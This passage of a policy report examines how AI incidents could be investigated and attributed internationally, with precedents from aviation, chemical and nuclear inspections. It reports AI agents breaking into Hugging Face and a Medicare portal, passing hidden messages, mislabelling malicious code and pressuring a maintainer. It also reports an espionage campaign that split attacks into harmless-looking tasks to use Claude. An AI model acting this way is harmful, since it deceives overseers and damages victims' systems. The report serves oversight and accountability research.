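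The rule on unrepaired flaws is the most important because governments also use flaws for spying. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, and since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. A body that sent details of every unrepaired flaw to all its members would be supplying their intelligence services. Telling only the maker reduces this risk, but could leave everyone exposed if the maker is slow to repair the flaw. Researchers often give the maker 90 days before they publish the details, or a week if attackers are already using the flaw.

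Victims will also want control over what the body publishes. The OPCW found the riot control agent CS in samples from Ukraine. Ukraine received the report on 14 February 2025 and asked the same day for its release to all members and the public (OPCW, 2025). A victim of an AI incident should have similar control over the release of its name, its data and the full report, but it should not be able to hold back a warning about software that thousands of others use.

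### What an international body could add

The power to shut down models should stay with companies and states. An international body that could switch off a developer's models would need access to its most sensitive systems. That access would make the body a target, and the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to allow it. Victims would also have to keep repairing their own networks, since they know them best. An international body would be more useful for quickly connecting companies, states and victims.

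The Hugging Face case shows how useful it can be to compare a victim's records with a developer's. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did not yet know that its own agents were involved. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A body that collected credentials and server names from victims and developers could look for matches as soon as it had lists from both. Each side could submit coded versions of the entries, so that the body could identify matches without receiving every password or address in readable form.

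The body could also forward suspension requests to cloud providers through their governments, and record how long each provider took to act. It could keep a register of experts with terms agreed in advance, and test it every year as the IAEA does. The most useful exercise would probably simulate an open-weight model attacking from several countries, with no developer to call.

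## Investigation and access to evidence

Matching a stolen password to a developer's records can show whose agents broke in, but not why they did it or whether they are likely to do it again. To answer those questions, investigators have to reconstruct what the agents did, what instructions they had and what their developer knew at the time. The victim holds little of this evidence, and much of it can disappear within weeks.

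### What investigators need

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and system logs | Which machines the agent entered, and when | Victim, cloud providers | Routine deletion, rebuilt machines |
| Transcripts of the agent's actions and written reasoning | What it did and apparently why | Whoever ran the agent | Deletion, system resets, false entries |
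| The exact version of the model | Whether the behaviour recurs | Developer; anyone, if open-weight | Updates, retirement |
| Test settings, such as prompts, tools and disabled safeguards | What the agent was supposed to do | Whoever ran the test | Engineers change them and keep no copy |
| Staff interviews | Who noticed what, and what they decided | Developer's employees | Fading memory, fear of dismissal |

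Containing an incident can destroy evidence. Rebuilding a compromised machine removes the intruder but also destroys the evidence on its disk unless someone copies it first. OpenAI followed good practice on 5 July when it took its package server offline and preserved the server's storage.

Routine deletion is probably a bigger danger. Many companies keep detailed logs for only 30 or 90 days. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare break-in 54 days after it happened, so a 30-day limit could have erased the best record. Aviation has lost evidence in a similar way. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which held only two hours of sound, recorded over the event because nobody switched it off in time.

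Surviving records may have gaps. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues did not show when each action took place, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. They also picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Investigators should check the completeness of records this way in every case, because a developer may not know what is missing from those it hands over.

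### Why a replay may fail

Running the model again under the same conditions may not reproduce an incident, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can lead to different actions. The original conditions may also be hard to restore, since websites change and companies repair flaws. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent was also reacting to messages from hundreds of others, and nobody could recreate that exactly.

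Rare behaviour is especially hard to reproduce. If an agent does something harmful with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a company that launches 30,000 agents has a 95 per cent chance of at least one harmful run, while an investigator who replays the test 300 times has only a 3 per cent chance of seeing one. These figures are invented, but they show why a few hundred clean replays would be weak evidence that a company running tens of thousands of agents had no harmful runs.

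Replays are better for testing a particular explanation. Investigators can change one condition, such as the wording of the instructions, and see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. This works best when the behaviour is fairly frequent.

### How states investigate air accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how states investigate accidents to civil aircraft:

1. The state where the accident happened secures the wreckage and recorders, notifies the other states involved and leads the investigation. It may delegate this to another state. For a crash in international waters, the state that registered the aircraft leads.
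2. The states of registry, of the operator, of design and of manufacture may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from companies such as Boeing. These representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. They may not release what they learn without the lead state's consent.
3. A state whose citizens died may send an expert, who has narrower rights.
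4. The lead state sends out a preliminary report within 30 days and aims to publish the final one within a year.
5. The states taking part have 60 days to comment on the draft. The lead state must either amend it or, if they ask, attach the comments that it rejects.

Under the annex, the inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Prosecutors can run a separate case, but they do not automatically get the cockpit recordings or witness statements. A court or other authority must first decide that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to future investigations. Disclosure can do harm because witnesses, such as mechanics, have good reason not to answer honestly if their answers could send them to prison.

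In practice the system depends on the lead state's good faith. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the inquiry because the crash was on its territory. Investigators did not read the flight recorders until July, in France. Canada and Ukraine both rejected the final report as inadequate. Delay is also common in ordinary cases. The airlines' trade association found in 2023 that fewer than half of the accident investigations from the previous five years had led to a published report.

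The right to comment has been more robust. Ethiopia's final report on the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash left out the latest American comments, so the US National Transportation Safety Board published them itself, which let readers compare the two versions.

An AI agreement could copy most of these roles. In the Medicare case, Australia would lead and the United States would take part as the state of design, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. But most of the evidence about OpenAI's agent was on the company's systems, whereas the wreckage from a crash is in the country that leads the inquiry. The agreement would therefore have to require the developer's home state to secure evidence for the lead state, a duty that investigations under Annex 13 mostly don't have to rely on. If an incident harmed people in many countries, the affected states would also have to agree on a lead state or let the incident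 response body choose one.

### Inspections that a government does not want

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than Annex 13 by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state cannot refuse, but under "managed access" it may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit which rooms inspectors enter. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

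No member appears to have requested an inspection of another member yet, probably because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site.

The timetable would also be a poor fit for AI. The inspected state has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before it must let the inspectors inside the site, though they can watch the exits for vehicles in the meantime. That may not be enough time to remove every trace of a chemical, but a company can delete transcripts in minutes, and inspectors watching the exits would not detect it.

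The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" when the information a state provides, including its explanations, is not enough for the agency to verify the state's nuclear material. The agency has used this power very rarely. In 1992 Romania's new government invited it to carry out a special inspection of the old regime's secret plutonium work. In February 1993 the agency requested access to two waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suspended that decision in June.

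Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Syria then cleared the site and put up a new building. It allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) one visit in 2008 and refused further ones. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, but it never used its power to request a special inspection.

Governments seem reluctant to use a right of access when doing so amounts to an accusation. An AI agreement would work better if it made access automatic once an incident has been escalated, so that no state has to allege bad faith to start an inquiry.

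### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI company so far is the one by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

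OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, the company invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could have declined, and the report would have relied on a much narrower selection.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the period, which ran from 26 June, when it said agents first gained administrator access to its package server, to 13 July, when it said they last made a meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found support for the end date in the transcripts.

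Important events still fell outside these dates. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team had noticed some of this around 26 May. Agents also got further into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers did not examine the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's internal inquiry. A foreign government would want to know about all of this, especially whether staff had missed a warning six weeks before the attack. OpenAI covered some of it in its own report and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication.

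OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the researchers' private report, and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A team with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

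The researchers could not replay the attack with its main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Sol made mistakes, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately described malicious code as harmless. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They warned that this dependence could weaken the investigation, Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. A second model from another developer could have checked a sample. An open-weight model could have done this on OpenAI's machines, without the transcripts being sent to a competitor.

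The New York Times reported criticism of these terms from Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI. In a passage the institute reproduced, she said that AI companies often ignore safety procedures from other industries. She argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite the owners' intellectual property, and that "it can be done for A.I. providers". METR and Redwood, by contrast, called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing data while its own inquiry was still going on. Both views can be right, because the access was unusually good for the AI industry but would be weak in aviation.

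Outsiders can learn much less without access. After the attack, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them says OpenAI refused to answer, according to Fortune. In another incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a dormant German programming wiki. Researchers reconstructed about 17,000 edits but could not tell whether the agents' tasks were part of training or testing (Simon 2026, *The Crowd in the Machine*).

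### Staff who talk to investigators

In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR during the investigation. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

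Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Either way, investigators may learn less in later inquiries, because engineers who aren't sure what they are allowed to say will probably give shorter answers. An agreement should protect employees who answer investigators' questions and state clearly what they may discuss. It should also let them speak without a manager or company lawyer in the room, if they prefer.

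### The British inquiry

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute held its own inquiry, and Anthropic separately assessed its model.

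Neither investigator was independent, because the institute was examining a test it had set up and Anthropic was examining a model it had trained. Each had a motive to stress the other's role. Readers can compare the two accounts, which helps, but an outside team would have been better placed to judge how much the open internet connection and the missing safeguards contributed. It could also have spoken for the software maintainer, who had not agreed to take part.

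### Minimum terms of access

| Inquiry | Who can start it | Who sets the scope | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air accident | State where it happened | That state | That state, but it must attach comments on request |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | State that requests it, within the convention | OPCW inspectors; the inspected state can comment |
| Special inspection | IAEA, or the state itself | IAEA, after consulting the state | IAEA |
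| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | OpenAI set the dates; both agreed the questions | The researchers, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

An international team investigating an AI incident would need at least four things.

The first is a preservation order, which the developer's government should issue within hours of a notice. It would cover transcripts, logs, test settings, internal messages about the incident and the exact model. The developer could block everyone else's access to the model but would have to keep it in a form that investigators can run. It should also send investigators a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would not expose false entries that agents had made before the files were hashed.

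Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a member can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares a formal request to see the data. But this serves criminal investigations, and China has not joined the convention, so an AI agreement would need its own version for safety inquiries. A large developer could afford the storage. At roughly 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the 50 petabytes that OpenAI was searching in October would cost about $1 million a month, less than the company was spending on two days of the search.

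Next, the team should be able to inspect evidence on the developer's premises without taking copies away. This can work, since the researchers analysed over a thousand unredacted transcripts during the six days at OpenAI, though AI agents did most of the reading. An international team should also be able to choose which records to see, run the model and extend the period under review if the evidence points outside it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to run the models involved and analyse training data too. Training data is the most sensitive of this evidence, and a team could reasonably leave it until other evidence fails to explain the behaviour.

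Managed access can protect trade secrets. A developer could hide a training method while showing, for instance, that it had not rewarded agents for breaking into other systems. If the investigators thought a hidden item mattered, a reviewer acceptable to both sides could read it and decide. The developer could still ask for cuts to the published report, but only to protect secrets, not to avoid embarrassment.

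Finally, the team should publish a list of everything it asked for and did not get, along with requests that companies met late or in part. Each entry would give the type of evidence, who refused it, the stated reason and whether the gap affected the findings. From an entry such as "Records from before 26 June, refused as out of scope", readers could see where to be careful without learning any secret. METR and Redwood's statement on redactions is a good start.

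On 16 November OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says they meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI. A company can end such agreements, which is a serious weakness when it dislikes the assessor's findings.

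### Objections from companies and security services

Companies worry most about intellectual property. An agent's raw reasoning is useful for distillation, so a developer has a commercial reason to limit how much of it others publish. This justifies limits on publication more than limits on what investigators may read. Companies may also fear that each visitor makes the theft of model weights more likely. Investigators can reduce that risk, but not remove it, by working on the developer's own machines and copying nothing.

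Lawsuits are a harder problem because a victim's lawyers would want the investigators' interviews, and a developer that expects this will tell its staff to say little. Protecting the interviews as Annex 13 does would help. The developer would not gain immunity, because a court could still obtain the original logs and question witnesses itself.

Some companies and politicians may also doubt that the investigators are neutral. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it uses access and computing credits from AI companies. An international team would need public money and members from several countries, including the developer's. It would still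 have to recruit from a small field in which most experts have worked for or with the companies they would investigate.

Security services have a different objection, that inspectors may be spies. In 1999, American officials said that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. An investigator inside a leading AI laboratory could learn about unpatched software flaws or an unreleased model's abilities, either of which would be valuable to a rival state.

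The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject named inspectors in advance, but not once an inspection has been announced. An AI body could adopt the same rule, and could also keep citizens of rival states away from the most sensitive material, as long as someone the victim's government trusts can see it. The United States and China would probably still refuse entry to laboratories that do classified work. A government that refused could have its own cleared experts examine the evidence and answer the inspectors' written questions. The inspectors could not check those answers, so they should report them separately from what they saw themselves.

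## What attribution has to establish

A government that blames another country for an AI attack often makes four claims at once. "China's AI attacked us", for example, implies that a Chinese model carried out the attack, that people in China were running the model, that they meant it to attack, and that the Chinese state is responsible for their actions. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

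### Which model acted

With a closed model, the best evidence is the developer's record of what the model received and produced. The victim sees only the results, such as network traffic and commands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that Hugging Face could recognise the kind of automated framework behind the attack but not the model that powered it. Analysts can sometimes identify a model by asking it test questions, but they can rarely question an attacker's agent, so they usually have to rely on the style of the code and notes it leaves behind.

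The style of an output is weak evidence of which model produced it, because models resemble each other. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the model's answers sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, possibly because its training data included ChatGPT's answers. A model distilled from another may share many of its traits, and an attacker can also instruct one model to imitate another.

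Investigators may identify the model with certainty and still not know who used it. If the model is open-weight, identifying it shows only who trained it. Hugging Face, for example, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to study the attack, so any traces of that model an outsider found there would have come from the defenders. If the model was stolen, the copy behaves exactly like the original but leaves nothing in the developer's logs. The developer could truthfully say that it had no record of the attack, but many people would not believe it.

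### Who was running it

To find the operator, investigators look at accounts, payments, internet addresses, language, working hours and the choice of targets. AI has weakened some of these clues, because agents can work at any hour and write fluently in most major languages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. It reports that a lone activist and loosely connected criminals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

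Account records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. The logs for those weeks would at first seem to implicate the key's owner. A developer can also see only how its own models are used, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that skilled attackers may choose open-source models to avoid the developer's monitoring.

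Some attackers plant false clues. The malware that disrupted computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features copied from North Korean hacking tools, and some analysts at first suspected North Korea. Researchers exposed the forgery when they noticed that one copied feature did not fit the rest of the file. The United States later charged Russian GRU officers. An AI agent could probably make a more consistent forgery with little effort.

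The more convincing attributions combine clues that would be hard to fake together. Anthropic links one group to Russia because its operator spoke Russian, it targeted Ukraine's government and drone industry, and it matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. An impostor could easily write in Russian, but would also have had to work hard at spying on people who interest the Russian government.

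### Whether anyone intended it

Evidence of intent lies mostly in records of the instructions people gave the agent, the tools they let it use and the steps they approved. Whoever ran the agent holds these records. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, investigators may never see the records.

The records can also mislead. In the espionage case Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers told its model Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Somebody who read only the transcripts might have mistaken the attack for an authorised test. A state that expected to be caught could deliberately write innocent-looking instructions and keep the real orders elsewhere.

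Many cases will fall between a deliberate attack and a pure accident. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it ran them with reduced safeguards and resumed testing after they had caused trouble. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* considers how Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply to such conduct, and finds the law less straightforward if the fault was negligence or recklessness in releasing the system. An accuser should therefore specify whether it alleges an order to attack, recklessness or a failure to take ordinary care.

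### A worked example

Suppose a company finds that a large group of AI agents has broken into its network. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that such a victim may have to decide whom to notify before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal enterprise, a state or a laboratory running a test. Before looking at the evidence, the investigators put the chance of a state operation at 0.5, criminals at 0.4 and a runaway test at 0.1. All figures here are invented.

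They then find signs that the agents acted without human direction. They judge that such signs would appear in 20 per cent of state operations, 10 per cent of criminal ones and 90 per cent of runaway tests. To update their estimates, they multiply each starting figure by the matching likelihood:

- state operation: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- criminals: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- runaway test: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The three results add up to 0.23. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.43, 0.17 and 0.39. A state operation is still the most likely explanation, though only just.

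Next, a developer searches the logs of its internal tests and finds the victim's stolen passwords. The investigators think such a match would turn up 90 per cent of the time if a runaway test was responsible, but only 1 per cent of the time under either of the other explanations. The same calculation now puts the probability of a runaway test at about 0.98. The table also shows the result if the search finds nothing.

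| Evidence | State operation | Criminals | Runaway test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Signs of autonomous action | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Those signs and a match in a developer's logs | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Those signs, but no match after all likely developers search | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Those signs, but no match after only a few developers search | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

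The victim could have studied its own network for weeks without getting near 0.98, because the developer had the deciding evidence. In the real case, Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI told it what the logs showed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

The starting probabilities matter less than they may seem to. If the investigators had given a runaway test a probability of only 0.01 and divided the rest between the other two explanations in the same proportion as before, the two pieces of evidence would still have raised the probability of a runaway test to about 0.84.

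The quality of the match matters more. Suppose a state could have taken over the developer's test systems, so that a state operation would leave such a match 30 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The probability that a runaway test caused the incident would then fall from 0.98 to about 0.73. A false denial by the developer could do more damage, because it would look like a search that found no match and so shift blame towards a state. An accuser should therefore treat a developer's silence or refusal to cooperate as very weak evidence against anyone else.

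### When a state answers for the act

The rules for holding a state responsible come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments largely accept the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. They set out four main grounds for attributing a person's conduct to a state.

| Route | Whose conduct counts | Hypothetical AI case |
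|---|---|---|
| State organs (Article 4) | Officials and soldiers acting in that role, and private bodies that depend completely on the state | A military cyber command sends an agent into a foreign network |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | Bodies that the law empowers to use governmental powers, when they use them | A company that defends government networks by law disables a server abroad |
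| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Private people who carry out a state's orders or act under its control | An intelligence agency hires criminals to run agents against a ministry |
| Adoption (Article 11) | Private people whose act the state later accepts as its own | A president claims a company's attack as a national operation |

Two more articles cover private people who fill in for absent authorities and rebels who become the government. These cases are rare.

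The Sino-European Expert Working Group stresses that a state does not become responsible for hackers under Article 8 merely because it encourages, shelters, funds or tolerates them, or gives them tools. In the distillation dispute, La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) quotes the American agencies as saying that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called the accusations unfounded. Even if the agencies are right, awareness alone would not make the companies' conduct an act of the Chinese state. Adoption is also hard to establish, since the state must identify the conduct and accept responsibility for it clearly and at the highest level.

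The routes differ when somebody exceeds their orders. A state answers for its own officials even if they disobey, as long as they act in an official capacity. The working group gives the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. But if a private group goes beyond the state's instructions, the extra conduct generally does not count as the state's. AI agents may exceed their instructions without anyone wanting them to, so whether the state is responsible depends largely on whether a ministry or a contractor was running them.

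### Effective control or overall control

Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a private group before the group's acts count as the state's. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. This test requires control over the particular operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail.

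In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test than effective control. It required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, which a state has when it supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its activities. The International Court of Justice kept to effective control in 2007, and most scholars and states that have taken a position agree with the court.

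The overall control test has some appeal for cyber operations, because a state can easily help hackers without being involved in each attack. The Sino-European group thinks the test could become a special rule for cyberspace, but considers it too early to say that it has. The group adds that many hacker collectives may be too loosely organised for the test to apply.

AI probably makes that last problem worse. One person with a thousand agents can now do work that used to need an organised group, but even supporters of the overall control test would apply the stricter one to an individual. A state could exploit this by backing a few talented people instead of a large team.

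### An agent that nobody told to attack

The Medicare breach shows how these rules apply to a private company. OpenAI is not part of the US government, and its staff were training and testing their own models, which does not exercise governmental power. The company works for the US military, but nothing public suggests that this run was part of that work. No official is known to have ordered the breach or controlled the run, and the US government has not adopted the conduct of OpenAI's agent as its own. On the public evidence, the United States is therefore not responsible for the break-in itself.

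The answer changes if a government agency runs the same agent. Suppose the NSA tested it and it broke into the same portal. The United States could not easily avoid responsibility by saying that nobody intended the break-in, because state responsibility does not normally depend on intent. Saying over a hotline that it was an accident may prevent retaliation, but it does not settle whether the United States is legally responsible.

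Legal attribution depends on human conduct, which is a complication when the person at the controls had no real influence over the system. According to Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, the relevant conduct may then be an earlier decision, such as a commander's choice to deploy a system without checking its reliability. If a human formally approves each step but has no time to judge it, that approval may not be enough of a link, so investigators have to look further up the chain of command.

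Boutin also considers treating a highly autonomous future system as an agent of the state in its own right, but warns that this would support the doubtful idea that machines have legal personality. The approach seems unnecessary for 2026 systems, since somebody still has to start them and set their limits.

### The duty of due diligence

A state can also be responsible for failing to deal with private conduct. Under the duty of due diligence, a state that knows of harm coming from its territory must take reasonable steps against it. The classic case began in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

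This is a promising model for AI because the victim has to show only that the state knew or must have known of the danger and could reasonably have done something about it, not who ran the agent or what they intended. The state is then responsible for failing to act rather than for the attack.

Australia would still have a weak claim over the Medicare breach. The agent entered the portal in June, and OpenAI apparently did not know about it until August. A government does not automatically know what its companies know, and it cannot stop a break-in that ended weeks before anybody noticed. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI had told the US government about the agents while they were still active and the government had done nothing.

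Requiring proof that a state knew of the harm could reward a government for staying ignorant, as could a duty to forward reports abroad. The Albanian case limits this problem a little, because the judges inferred knowledge partly from how closely Albania watched its coast. Boutin adds that human rights law requires states to regulate private technology companies within their jurisdiction where that is necessary to protect people. How much regulation this requires is unclear.

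States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Britain and Israel have expressed doubts, and a UN text of 2015 includes a similar expectation only as a voluntary norm. The European members of the Sino-European group think that a state must at least stop a wrongful cyber operation that is still running from or through its territory. Their Chinese colleagues emphasise the 2015 text's point that an attack's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. Both can be right, because a state may have to stop an attack that is not attributable to it.

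### Whether existing law is enough

Boutin finds no "responsibility gap" for states that use military AI, since their decisions to develop, buy or deploy it are human conduct. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that judges can ask what harm an operation did, whether the state's conduct caused it, and whether the state could reasonably have foreseen it. They can do this without reconstructing the reasoning of any person or model. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malware built to damage Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which spread well beyond its target in a way that was foreseeable even if nobody wanted it.

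This is persuasive for AI that states deploy, which is what both scholars mainly write about. It helps less with a private company's agent, because a company does not become part of the state by causing foreseeable harm.

Some scholars would change the rules by applying the overall control test to cyber operations. Others would reverse the burden of proof and require the state whose networks an attack came from to show that it was not responsible, arguing that it has better access to the facts. The Sino-European group finds no basis for this reversal in current law. The reversal would also be easy to abuse, since an attacker could route an operation through a rival's data centres and leave the rival to prove its innocence.

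Another proposal is strict liability, which would make a state pay for certain damage even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Boutin thinks states should debate this for military AI but notes that it would require new rules. One precedent is a 1972 convention on space law, which makes a state liable for damage on the ground from any object launched by it or from its territory, even if the launch was private. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

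Under a similar rule for AI, Australia could claim from the United States in the Medicare case without showing that any official knew of the agent. But satellites are easier to attribute, because few states can launch them and radar can usually show whose satellite fell. The victim of an AI incident would still have to establish which model acted and who was running it. The United States and China, which would face most of the claims, are also unlikely to agree to such a rule soon. Due diligence combined with mandatory reporting is a more realistic aim, since each report would make it harder for a government to say it did not know.

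### How sure a state has to be

International courts have no single standard of proof. Scholars usually distinguish four, which from weakest to strongest are:

- prima facie evidence, which is enough unless somebody rebuts it
- a preponderance of evidence, which outweighs the evidence on the other side
- clear and convincing evidence
- proof beyond reasonable doubt

The prevailing view is that the standard should rise with the severity of the planned response. None of the four standards is officially defined as a number, but the 0.43 in the worked example would not be a preponderance, because a state operation was still less likely than not. A government at that stage could reasonably ask questions through a hotline but would have no good case for retaliation.

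In court, the state that makes an accusation normally has to prove it. The Chinese members of the Sino-European group would extend this principle to disputes outside court. The European members would not extend it in the strict sense, and they argue that no fixed standard applies outside court, although a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break the law. A heavy burden of proof on the victim is awkward in AI incidents because the victim often lacks the logs.

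A government might therefore be tempted to steal the logs. In the Albanian case, the British navy swept the strait without Albania's consent and brought back mines as evidence. The judges condemned the operation but still relied on what it found. The European experts would let a state base an attribution on unlawfully obtained evidence, provided the attribution is correct and the state answers separately for how it got the evidence. The Chinese experts would generally reject such evidence. If spies hacked a developer to get its transcripts, the two governments could end up arguing about the theft instead of the incident.

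### Anthropic's report of November 2025

Companies sometimes make attributions that people usually expect from governments. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, informed some of the targets and worked with authorities. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

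The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators built a system that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review and approve it. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work.

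Anthropic knew which model had acted because the accounts were on its own service. The evidence of intent was strong, since people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The public evidence about who those people were is much weaker. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, points out that the report did not disclose how the company had identified the hackers.

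China's foreign ministry responded the next day. A spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the details, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). China says much the same about most such accusations, so the denial is weak evidence of innocence. But the objection that Anthropic had published no evidence of a link to the state was fair. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding it, such as protecting its detection methods. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, which makes outside checks more valuable, though it is not a reason to assume that Anthropic was wrong.

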